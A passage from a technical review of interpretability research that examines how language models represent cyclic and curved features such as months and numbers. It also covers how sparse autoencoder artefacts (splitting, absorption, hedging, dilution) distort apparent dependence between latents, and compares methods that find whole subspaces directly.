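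In an idealised calendar, the values of the 12 months always follow a smooth wave around the year. If the autoencoder gives each month a direction on a circle in a plane, with ‖wᵢ‖² = 1/6, a month's own direction supplies only a sixth of its output, and the other 11 months supply the rest. If all 12 months are equally active, their contributions cancel.

The same mechanism works for real words, though less neatly. The autoencoder's output for "Christmas" was only about 0.2 when that was the only word in the input. Adding words such as "December" and "day" pushed the output closer to 1. When these words appeared without "Christmas", ReLU and a negative offset prevented a false positive. Surrounding words also improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. One autoencoder can therefore both use interference and filter it out, even for the same word.

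Tight compression favours sharing dimensions because there isn't room to keep the words apart. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours sharing because it requires less total weight. Giving each of d words its own direction and filtering out the noise requires squared weights that add up to about d, while projecting the words onto m shared dimensions requires only m. For the idealised calendar, that is 2 instead of 12. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

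Prieto and colleagues tested whether the months depended on ReLU by training a linear decoder without it. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, although no two months were perpendicular. The months therefore don't need ReLU's filtering, but this result doesn't show how much they help one another, because a linear decoder could also recover them accurately if their directions overlapped only slightly. The comparison between words in isolation and in context is better evidence of how much they help. Linear recovery was also uncommon. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, it worked for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder.

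Circles and curves become less pronounced as an autoencoder gains capacity. In a small test with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, the autoencoder kept the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, placed features in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and gave every feature its own perpendicular direction at 12. With the Wikipedia text, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still in order.

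A word embedding learns to reproduce the scores between words, so it preserves the months' graded similarities even when it has extra dimensions. The autoencoder is trained to output each word separately, so those similarities don't help it once it has enough dimensions. A language model predicts text, and similar words are likely to follow "December" and "January", so keeping the two close can help it predict even when there is room to separate them. The calendar circles in models with thousands of dimensions are therefore easier to explain by what the models predict than by compression alone. Compression may still contribute, since these models probably have far more features than dimensions.

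### Circles without correlated inputs

Prieto and colleagues also describe two cases in which correlations can't be the cause. In the first, a network learns to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113 like a clock with 113 hours. In the second, a network learns to give the direction, such as north-west, from one of the 1,000 largest US cities to another. Each pair of inputs appears only once, so no two numbers or cities tend to occur together. The first network still arranged its numbers in circles, and the second arranged its cities in a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

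One explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is the case, such as whether a token is the word "cat". The directions of these features need no particular arrangement, so any structure among them comes from correlations and limited dimensions. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting latitude against longitude gives a map, and plotting the cosine of an angle against its sine gives a circle, even if the network has dimensions to spare.

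The networks depended on these quantities. Prieto and colleagues either kept only the dimensions that carried the values or removed only those dimensions:

| Network | Normal accuracy | Only the values kept | Only the values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition with wrap-around | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Symmetry in the task, rather than the text, may also matter. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports 20 training runs for each of several artificial tasks. Runs reached perfect accuracy on new examples once their representations respected the task's symmetry closely enough, and runs that never got that close did not. This correlation across runs doesn't establish that the symmetry caused the success.

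### Telling the two origins apart

Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that a linear probe can read the time of year from month words even if no task ever required it. A circle that comes purely from text is therefore also value-coding by the definition above, so a successful linear probe doesn't show where the circle came from.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the way its parts occur together. This works for their examples, since months are correlated in Wikipedia and the numbers in the addition task are not. The check is less useful for cities in a large language model, because nearby cities occur together in text and their coordinates also help answer questions. Co-occurrence and usefulness therefore both predict a map.

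Changing the training data is a more direct test. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did this for the numbers from 0 to 999. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and looked for repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings. They also tested whether a linear probe could identify a number's last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

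| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with frequencies preserved | about 0 |

The repeating patterns survived every change because the frequencies of numbers in text already have these periods. The ability to tell last digits apart, however, depended on which numbers occurred with which words and with one another. Periodic structure can therefore reflect word frequencies without helping to tell the numbers apart.

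Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the models had to produce the answer in three-digit blocks, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When the whole answer fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance and the patterns varied between runs. Training on sums written in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead. Training on text and training on arithmetic can therefore lead to similar number representations, and inspecting a trained model may not be enough to tell which one produced them.

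Nobody seems to have run the same experiment for days and months. Removing sentences that mention two months wouldn't be enough, since seasonal words can restore the circle. One could instead replace every month in ordinary text with a random one and leave calendar calculations intact. If the circle survived, the calculations would be sufficient to produce it. Another test is to compare the sizes of the circle and its ripples with those the text account predicts from word counts. There is no reason to expect a circle learned for a calculation to match them.

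### Beyond word embeddings

Theories of word embeddings leave out context. A word embedding has one vector for "May", which represents both the month and the verb, and this pulls it away from the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in a language model when the prompt was just the word "May". When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theories can explain why the months form a circle, but not how the layers move "May" onto it.

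What a model learns from a text also depends on the model's architecture. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same text as their transformers. It developed even stronger periodic patterns, but probes for the last digit stayed near chance. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, largely solved the problem. A theory based only on word counts can't explain that difference. Karkada and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex ones, which may be why such a theory works as well as it does.

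Some curves don't involve words. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a property of a position in a line, and no word in the text names it, so its curve is more likely to come from the need to predict line breaks. Storan and colleagues also note that most families of words may not have a clear symmetry, so the theory makes no comparable prediction for them.

Explaining why a structure forms does not explain how a model uses it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, cites symmetry in data and in tasks as explanations for curved representations, but leaves open which parts of them a given computation uses. The weekday circle may show this difference, since a circle inherited from text would not need to be suited to arithmetic. The text account explains the positions of the day names, but gives no reason for a model to use the space between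 them. That agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B has seven separate regions instead of a continuous ring, and with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same model adds months on number circles.

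## How much of the dependence comes from the autoencoder?

An autoencoder's latents are only estimates of the model's features, so the latents can be dependent when the features are not, and the features can be dependent in ways the latents don't show. The autoencoder's width matters most, because it determines whether one latent has to cover several features or several latents can share a single feature. As autoencoders for GPT-2 Small get wider, their latents fire together less often, but this doesn't mean the latents are becoming independent.

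### General latents and combined ones

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a narrow autoencoder might have separate latents for "red" and "circle", while a wide one could have a single latent for "red circle". The narrow autoencoder's two latents fire together on red circles. The wide autoencoder needs only one latent for them, so the joint firing disappears even though the language model is the same.

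*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can represent them with six latents, two of which fire for each coloured shape. A large one can use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours.

Suppose nine tokens in 1,000 mention a coloured shape, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. In a small autoencoder, "red" and "circle" each fire on three tokens and fire together on one, which is 111 times as often as chance predicts. A large autoencoder has a separate latent for each combination, and no two of these nine latents ever fire together. Among the nine tokens alone, "red" and "circle" are independent, but the nine combined latents are not, because whenever one fires the other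 eight don't.

To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more general directions. For the Albert Einstein latent, these included directions for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The general directions also resembled those in an autoencoder with 3,072 latents. But the general directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the latents of a wide autoencoder are not just combinations of those in a narrow one.

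### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a general latent in a narrow autoencoder becomes several specific latents in a wide one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on words starting with a lower-case "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". No word starts with both, so splitting produces latents that exclude each other.

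In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. One latent in layer 3 fires on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. Removing only the part of this latent outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

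Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific one fired. For 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| | General | Specific | Both | Phi |
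|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the data | 250 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Latents in the autoencoder | 200 | 50 | 0 | −0.11 |

The features are strongly positively correlated, but their latents are negatively correlated. The specific latent's direction is the sum of both features' directions, so its cosine similarity with the general latent is 0.71. A search for similar directions would link the two latents, but a search for latents that fire together would not. Clarke and colleagues suspected the same pattern in the latent for "one" in Gemma 2 2B.

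Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Latents fire together less often in wider autoencoders, and some of that decline could therefore come from general latents failing to fire where specific ones do. The size of this effect is unknown. The measurements cover only first letters, and they probably underestimate absorption because they count only cases where a single latent clearly replaces the general one.

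### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an autoencoder is too narrow to have a latent for every feature, it mixes part of a missing feature into the latent for a correlated one. They call this hedging. It comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features and an autoencoder with one latent. Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present. The squared error is then lowest if the latent's direction is the average input with feature 1 minus the average input without it:

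d = a₁ + [ p(2 | 1) − p(2 | not 1) ] · a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the features' directions, and the brackets contain the difference that feature 1 makes to the probability of feature 2. If the features are independent, this difference is zero. The four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested agree with the formula:

| Relation between the features | p(2 given 1) | p(2 given not 1) | Difference | What the latent learned |
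|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the second case, the latent's component along feature 2 was about a quarter of its component along feature 1. This is slightly more than the formula gives, because the latent also fired more strongly when both features were present. With a second latent, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly. But a second latent doesn't help when one feature occurs only with the other, because absorption then replaces hedging.

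To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, the new latents should take over those parts, and the old directions should move. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones and subtracted the result for random directions.

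In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging decreased as autoencoders got wider. It was much stronger in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In a separate test, a single latent was added to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in those links.

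Hedging can make latents look related even when their main features rarely occur together. If two latents both contain part of a third feature, their directions are slightly more similar, and both are more likely to fire when the third feature is present. Chanin and colleagues didn't measure joint firing, but this effect should weaken in wider autoencoders, just as joint firing does.

### Three ways to represent a curve

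So far, each feature has had a single direction. If a feature is really a curve, such as a circle of days, several latents have to share it, and the dependence between them depends on how the autoencoder divides it up. Bhalla and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a few latents span the curve's subspace, and the same ones fire for every point.
- **Tiling:** each latent covers one stretch of the curve and excludes the others.
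- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping stretches, so several fire for each point, but no small group covers the whole curve.

Bhalla and colleagues call the second case shattering and use "tiling" for both the second and the third.

Suppose 1% of tokens lie on a circle, spread evenly around it. An autoencoder with a suitable offset could capture the circle with two latents. It could also tile it with 12 latents that each cover 30 degrees, or dilute it across 12 latents that each cover 120 degrees:

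| | Latents | Active per point | Joint firing compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| Tiling | 12 | 1 | Never |
| Dilution | 12 | 4 | 75 to 225 times for 36 pairs, never for the other 30 |

The latents for the same circle can therefore fire together, exclude each other or do some of both. Bhalla and colleagues propose using the average sign of the Ising couplings within a group to distinguish capture, tiling and dilution. The average should be close to +1 for capture, close to −1 for tiling and in between for dilution. If the couplings in the example had the same signs as the joint firing, the average for dilution would be 0.09.

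This test can misclassify a compact representation. Two latents can't cover a plane without a suitable offset, because latents can't be negative, but four can, with one for each half of each axis. The two latents on an axis never fire together, but each of the other four pairs does for some points. The average sign would be about 0.33, which could be mistaken for dilution even though these four latents cover the plane.

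### When is capture possible?

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when an autoencoder captures a curve. Suppose the curve lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, k of the autoencoder's decoder directions span exactly that subspace, and all pairs of decoder directions in the autoencoder have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). If the autoencoder reconstructs the curve with a small error, an ideal method of choosing latents can reconstruct every point on the curve using only the k latents whose directions span the subspace, with an error of similar size.

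These conditions are hard to meet. For a plane, the limit on cosine similarity is 1/3. Engels and colleagues linked latents in Mistral 7B only if their similarity was above 0.5, so an autoencoder with even one such cluster violates the condition. The theorem also assumes that training has already found k latents that span the subspace, which is the hardest part. The ideal method picks latents one after another, while a real encoder computes all their values at once. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible under these conditions, but it doesn't show that training produces it.

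### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues also checked for capture directly, using the same artificial data on which they tested Ising couplings. Each input combined four of 48 shapes, which came in eight types: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of rings), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They trained autoencoders with between 3 and 25 active latents per input. For each shape, they chose as many latents as the shape has dimensions and measured how well those latents alone could rebuild it.

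The score was highest with about four active latents and fell with fewer or more. With many more, several redundant latents fired for each point, and the shapes became diluted.

The autoencoder can't have fully captured all the shapes, even at the highest score. The shapes have about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once would take ten or eleven active latents. With only four active latents, each shape gets one on average, which isn't enough to specify a point's position on a circle. This may be why the Ising couplings formed their clearest groups at 8 to 16 active latents.

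The test is also less crowded than a language model. The 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total, so they would fit into the data's 128 dimensions without superposition. They did overlap, because the researchers placed them at random, but a language model probably has to store far more shapes.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs, which differ in how they limit or organise the active latents, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts including colours, ages, temperatures, days and years, they again selected the latents that best explained the hidden states and measured how well those latents could rebuild the states. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each concept should need, and they conclude that current autoencoders dilute curves across many latents.

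The result is an average over concepts and designs, so some autoencoder may still capture one of the concepts. The researchers also knew exactly what each shape contributed to an input in the artificial test, but in Llama they had only the hidden states for prompts such as "It's {time} on {day}", which vary with the time as well as the day. Some of the extra latents may represent these other differences instead of the concept.

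Bhalla and colleagues also compared different autoencoders for the same layer. The decoder directions matched poorly, and so did the firing patterns on random text. But when they compared only activations for a single concept, the arrangement of its values matched closely across autoencoders. The arrangement therefore seems to come from the language model, while the way individual latents divide it up depends much more on the autoencoder.

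### Can a curve use up the extra width?

An autoencoder can use additional latents either to represent new features or to divide a known curve more finely. Michaud and colleagues calculated which use reduces the training loss more. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is small, each extra latent on a curve continues to reduce the loss slightly.

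If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1 + β) / (1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an autoencoder twice as wide finds about 62% more features rather than 100%. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and every other feature needed only one latent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the curve took up nearly all the other latents.

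Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. On artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and an autoencoder could use at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as weekdays and months do in GPT-2, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. This second result is the best argument that the problem doesn't occur in practice.

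The estimate of α, 0.5 to 0.7, is based on how quickly firing rates fall between common and rare latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. However, the measured slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and the formula used makes the slope −(1 + α), so α would be negative. The number of features would then grow as fast as the autoencoder's width. Neither the positive nor the negative estimate is reliable, because splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire.

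Decoder directions give little sign that curves take up large numbers of latents. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, Michaud and colleagues examined the latents whose decoder directions were nearly identical to a neighbour's. In every case, the neighbour didn't fire once across more than 250 million tokens, so the two latents weren't covering different parts of the same curve.

This seems to conflict with the many latents per concept in Llama 3.1 8B. One possible explanation is that real curves ripple through many more dimensions than their basic shape requires, as the curve for the months of the year does, so even two latents per dimension would add up to a large group. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how ripples would affect their results.

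### What does the decline in joint firing show?

Clarke and colleagues find the decline encouraging because it suggests that latents in wide autoencoders are easier to interpret separately. On this reading, narrow autoencoders force features to share latents, and extra width separates them. Alternatively, the extra latents could divide the same curves into smaller pieces. Joint firing would then fall even though the latents remained dependent.

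A circle shows how this could happen. Suppose the latents are evenly spaced and each point activates the two nearest ones:

| Latents on the circle | Pairs that sometimes fire together | Pairs that never do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 18% | 82% |
| 24 | 9% | 91% |

The circle is the same in every row, and the latents are never independent. But this version doesn't fit all of the GPT-2 results, because Clarke and colleagues found that groups shrink as width grows. Here the Jaccard similarity between neighbours is 1/3 for any number of latents, so the latents would form one group that grows with width. The second reading fits better if the pieces also stop overlapping, because then no two latents would fire together and each would appear isolated.

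Leask and colleagues provide evidence that wider autoencoders find new features, but also that some of the joint firing disappears because latents combine. They moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, using the layer of GPT-2 Small in which Clarke and colleagues studied width. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one. Adding such latents generally improved the reconstruction, so they contained new information. The rest were mostly new versions of existing latents. When the researchers replaced the old versions with these, the average number of active latents fell, as we would expect if one latent took the place of several that used to fire together.

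Artificial data could show how much each effect contributes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes 35 autoencoders of width 4,096 trained on data with about 16,000 known features, and a control whose latents match 4,096 of those features exactly. Any dependence between the control's latents comes from the data, so if the latents of a trained autoencoder show a different amount, the autoencoder caused the difference. Researchers could add circles to data of this kind and train autoencoders of several widths while keeping L0 fixed.

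In a language model, researchers could follow one group of latents from a narrow autoencoder to a wide one, using prompts that all involve the same concept. This would also make exclusion easier to detect. Two independent latents that each fire on 5% of 10,000 prompts should fire together about 25 times, so never firing together would be clear evidence of dependence. The possible explanations predict different results:

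| What the extra width does | Dependence between the wide latents on these prompts | Arrangement of their directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separates independent features | Close to zero | No shared curve |
| Combines features, as in "red circle" | Exclusion | A grid of combinations |
| Divides a curve | Exclusion, except perhaps between neighbours | The original curve |
| Causes absorption | Exclusion between general and specific latents | Specific directions that include the general one |

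Joint firing would decline in all four cases, so the measurements by Clarke and colleagues can't distinguish between them.

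## Can subspaces be found directly, instead of one direction at a time?

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to work out after training which latents belong together. Searching for whole subspaces from the start would avoid this step. Signal-processing researchers have had a method for this since the 1990s, and newer methods apply the idea to language models. Some divide the space of hidden states into independent parts, and others train autoencoders whose units are subspaces.

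### Independent subspace analysis

Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen pick up two heartbeats, and each electrode records a different mixture of them. Independent component analysis separates mixtures of this kind by looking for one-dimensional signals that are statistically independent. But a single heart produces an electrical signal with several dimensions, according to *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021), and these dimensions depend on one another. Independent subspace analysis therefore looks for groups of signals. It allows any dependence within a group but none between groups:

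x = As, with p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂) · …

Here x is the recording, A is the unknown mixing matrix, and each sᵢ is a group of one or more signals. Jean-François Cardoso described this model in 1998. *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) fits it by minimising the mutual information between groups.

Engels and colleagues also use independence to define when a feature is separable. Independent subspace analysis could split any group that contained two independent parts, so the groups that remain are inseparable. But the two approaches treat mixtures differently. The analysis would keep the ten dog breeds from the earlier example together in one ten-dimensional group, while Engels and colleagues would count them as ten features.

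Independent subspace analysis also leaves the axes within each group undetermined. *Subspace Clustering in Wavelet Packets Domain* (2024) notes that any invertible linear transformation within a group is equally valid. For the days of the week, the method could recover the plane but not a preferred pair of axes.

In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied a version of the method to small patches of photographs. Many of the subspaces responded to edges of a particular orientation. The length of a patch's projection onto such a subspace gave the strength of the edge, and the projection's direction gave the exact position of the edge's light and dark bands. Newer autoencoders with grouped units use length and direction in the same way.

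Compositional Concept Extraction (Stein et al., 2024) was an early method for finding subspaces directly in neural networks. It looks for a subspace in which the data form clear clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. It then removes that subspace from the data and searches the remainder for another. The researcher sets the number and size of the subspaces in advance.

### Minimising the distance between neighbours

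Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole space of hidden states into perpendicular subspaces. They reason that features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference, while features that often occur together need perpendicular directions. To check this, they trained a toy network with 12 dimensions on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature active per group. The network stored each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the other. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups occurred together less often, and the subspaces were no longer quite perpendicular.

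To find such subspaces without knowing the features, Huang and Hahn rotate the hidden states, cut the rotated list of numbers into blocks, and treat each block as a subspace. They train the rotation R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ (distance from state n to its nearest neighbour within subspace s)

where N is the number of hidden states.

Suppose that each of 840 hidden states represents a day and a month, chosen independently, with the days on a circle in one plane and the months on a circle in another. The states form seven clumps of about 120 points in the day plane and twelve clumps of about 70 in the month plane. If we instead pair one day coordinate with one month coordinate, the states form up to 84 clumps of about ten points each. Neighbours are further apart in these sparser clumps, so the objective favours the correct division.

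The objective also has an interpretation in terms of dependence. Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of variables:

C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … − H(X₁, X₂, …)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and C is zero only if all the subspaces are independent. Rotating the space doesn't change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the separate subspaces lowers C. A standard estimate of entropy averages the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour, so shorter distances suggest lower entropy. This argument is only approximate because Huang and Hahn average the distances themselves. They found that taking logarithms didn't help.

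The rotation alone doesn't determine how many subspaces there should be, so Huang and Hahn start with many small subspaces of equal size and merge some of them during training. They estimate the mutual information between each pair and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. They merge pairs that score above a threshold, continue training, and stop when no pair exceeds it. In a toy network with four groups of features, the two pairs that belonged together scored 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair scored below 0.03. The method recovered the right number and sizes of subspaces in two of four toy networks and came close in the other two, where the rotation got stuck before it had fully separated the groups.

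### Tests on known circuits

Huang and Hahn then tested their method on GPT-2 Small, using two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out what information the model uses and where. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

For each piece of information, they changed the prompt and patched one subspace at a time. If a single subspace holds the information, only that subspace should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for the whole effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. For comparison, they built subspaces by clustering latents, adapting the method of Engels and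 colleagues.

| Information | Layer | Clustered latents | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The two methods are almost equal on these figures, averaging 0.68 and 0.69. But a very large subspace will hold most kinds of information because of its size. Huang and Hahn therefore repeated the calculation after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. Averaged over all three versions, their method scored 0.71 and clustered latents scored 0.56. PCA scored at most 0.38, and a random division 0.21. Clustering latents thus seems to have concentrated the information partly by creating large subspaces.

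Huang and Hahn's method beat the best result for clustered latents with 22 of the 24 settings they tried, so choosing the best settings for both methods on these same tests doesn't explain the gap. A stronger objection to this comparison is that Engels and colleagues designed their clustering to find a few small features, not to divide up a whole space. In the adapted version, each cluster gets only the directions that earlier clusters left over.

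Most of the subspaces in layer 4 have recognisable roles. Huang and Hahn interpreted them by searching about a million hidden states for ones that were similar within a given subspace. One subspace represents the previous token, another the token's position in the text, and another the general topic. Several represent the current token and its immediate context. Huang and Hahn could not explain two of the eleven.

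They also applied the method to two larger models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B. They falsely told Qwen that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked which field his prize was in. On prompts like this, the model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When they patched one 256-dimensional subspace with states from a prompt about an invented person, the model did so every time. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only how the model copied answers from the prompt.

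These subspaces are much larger than the weekday plane. The smallest in GPT-2 has 32 dimensions, because Huang and Hahn started with blocks of that size. Smaller blocks might not isolate the weekdays either. A token can't be both "Tuesday" and "poodle", so words aren't independent of one another, and a method that looks for independent groups may keep the whole vocabulary together. The method is therefore better suited to finding the roles that information plays, such as "previous token", than to separating the concepts that can fill a role.

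### Triangles in Gemma 2 9B

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson uses k-subspace clustering to search for belief states. The method assigns each decoder direction to its closest subspace, refits each subspace to the directions assigned to it, and repeats. If a model tracks which of three conditions holds, its beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1. The possible beliefs fill a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one condition.

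Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on data from five independent hidden processes and recovered all five. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Levinson then selected 13 candidate groups of latents whose combined output was best described by a shape with at least three corners. The shape was a triangle for 11 of the groups and had four corners for the other two. When Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes, only three groups passed the same screening.

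A triangle can also appear when separate latents each cover one part of it, without any mixture of beliefs. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Three candidates passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed in both regions, so five passed in at least one. The results table shows no random group passing, although its caption mentions one.

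This is weak evidence for belief states. If the five passes were distributed at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time. The random groups were also larger on average (17 to 51 latents, compared with 4 to 26), so they had more chances to contain a single latent that predicts well. And a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, which gives it an advantage over any single latent. Comparing it with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

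Only one candidate also responded more strongly to steering than the random groups did. Its six latents seem to distinguish first, second and third person. Steering towards a corner produced text that matched that corner's description 42% of the time, compared with 15 to 36% for the random groups. But the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in ordinary text, so the clearest structure is a line between first and third person.

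### Autoencoders with grouped units

A more direct approach is to change the autoencoder so that each unit has a small subspace instead of a single direction, and the sparsity limit applies to whole units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, describes this as separating which features are present from where the hidden state lies within each one.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Dalili and Mahdavi, applies the idea to language models. Group k has an encoder matrix Eₖ, which turns a hidden state h into a few coordinates, and a decoder matrix Dₖ, which turns them back into a vector:

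ĥ = Σ DₖEₖh, over the s groups with the largest ‖Eₖh‖

The length of Eₖh determines whether a group is active, and the direction can give the value, such as the month. An additional penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group. The vision version in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) is even simpler because its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, so there is only one matrix to learn.

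Grouping latents removes one cause of feature splitting. Suppose an autoencoder penalises the sum of its latents' values, and a point at distance 1 from the origin lies halfway between the directions of two perpendicular latents. The penalty is 1.41 if the autoencoder uses both latents, but 1 if it uses a third latent that points straight at the point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with this penalty, adding such latents lowers the loss even when the existing ones already span the feature. In a grouped autoencoder, the penalty is the same for every direction within a group.

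They also prove a lower bound on the number of latents an autoencoder needs to represent a feature with d dimensions when only k latents can be active at once, where k is less than d. For an error of ε, this number grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d − k)/k). With one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many latents for a circle, but about 128 times as many for a feature that fills eight dimensions.

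For GPT-2 Small, they trained 4,096 groups of six dimensions each, with 20 groups active per token. They compared this with three standard designs that had the same total number of decoder directions:

| Measure | Best standard design | Grouped units |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's predictive ability preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
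| Accuracy in identifying, for example, which weekday is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| How well a written description predicts a unit's activity | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Grouped units therefore reduce absorption, but they reconstruct the hidden states less accurately and are harder to describe in words. The result for identifying weekdays and other concepts partly reflects Dalili and Mahdavi's test setup, which allowed each model one group of six dimensions or up to six latents. If an autoencoder had a perfect latent for each of the 12 months, six of them could identify six months but couldn't tell the other six apart. Accuracy would be at most 58% with equally common months, even though all 12 latents together would identify every month.

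In Mistral 7B, one group contains the whole ring of months in calendar order. Removing this group's subspace from the hidden state lowered the probability that the model would name a month next from 86% to 41%. Removing the weekday group's subspace left it at 85%. This shows that the month group's subspace affects whether the model names a month, but it doesn't show that the position on the ring determines which month it names.

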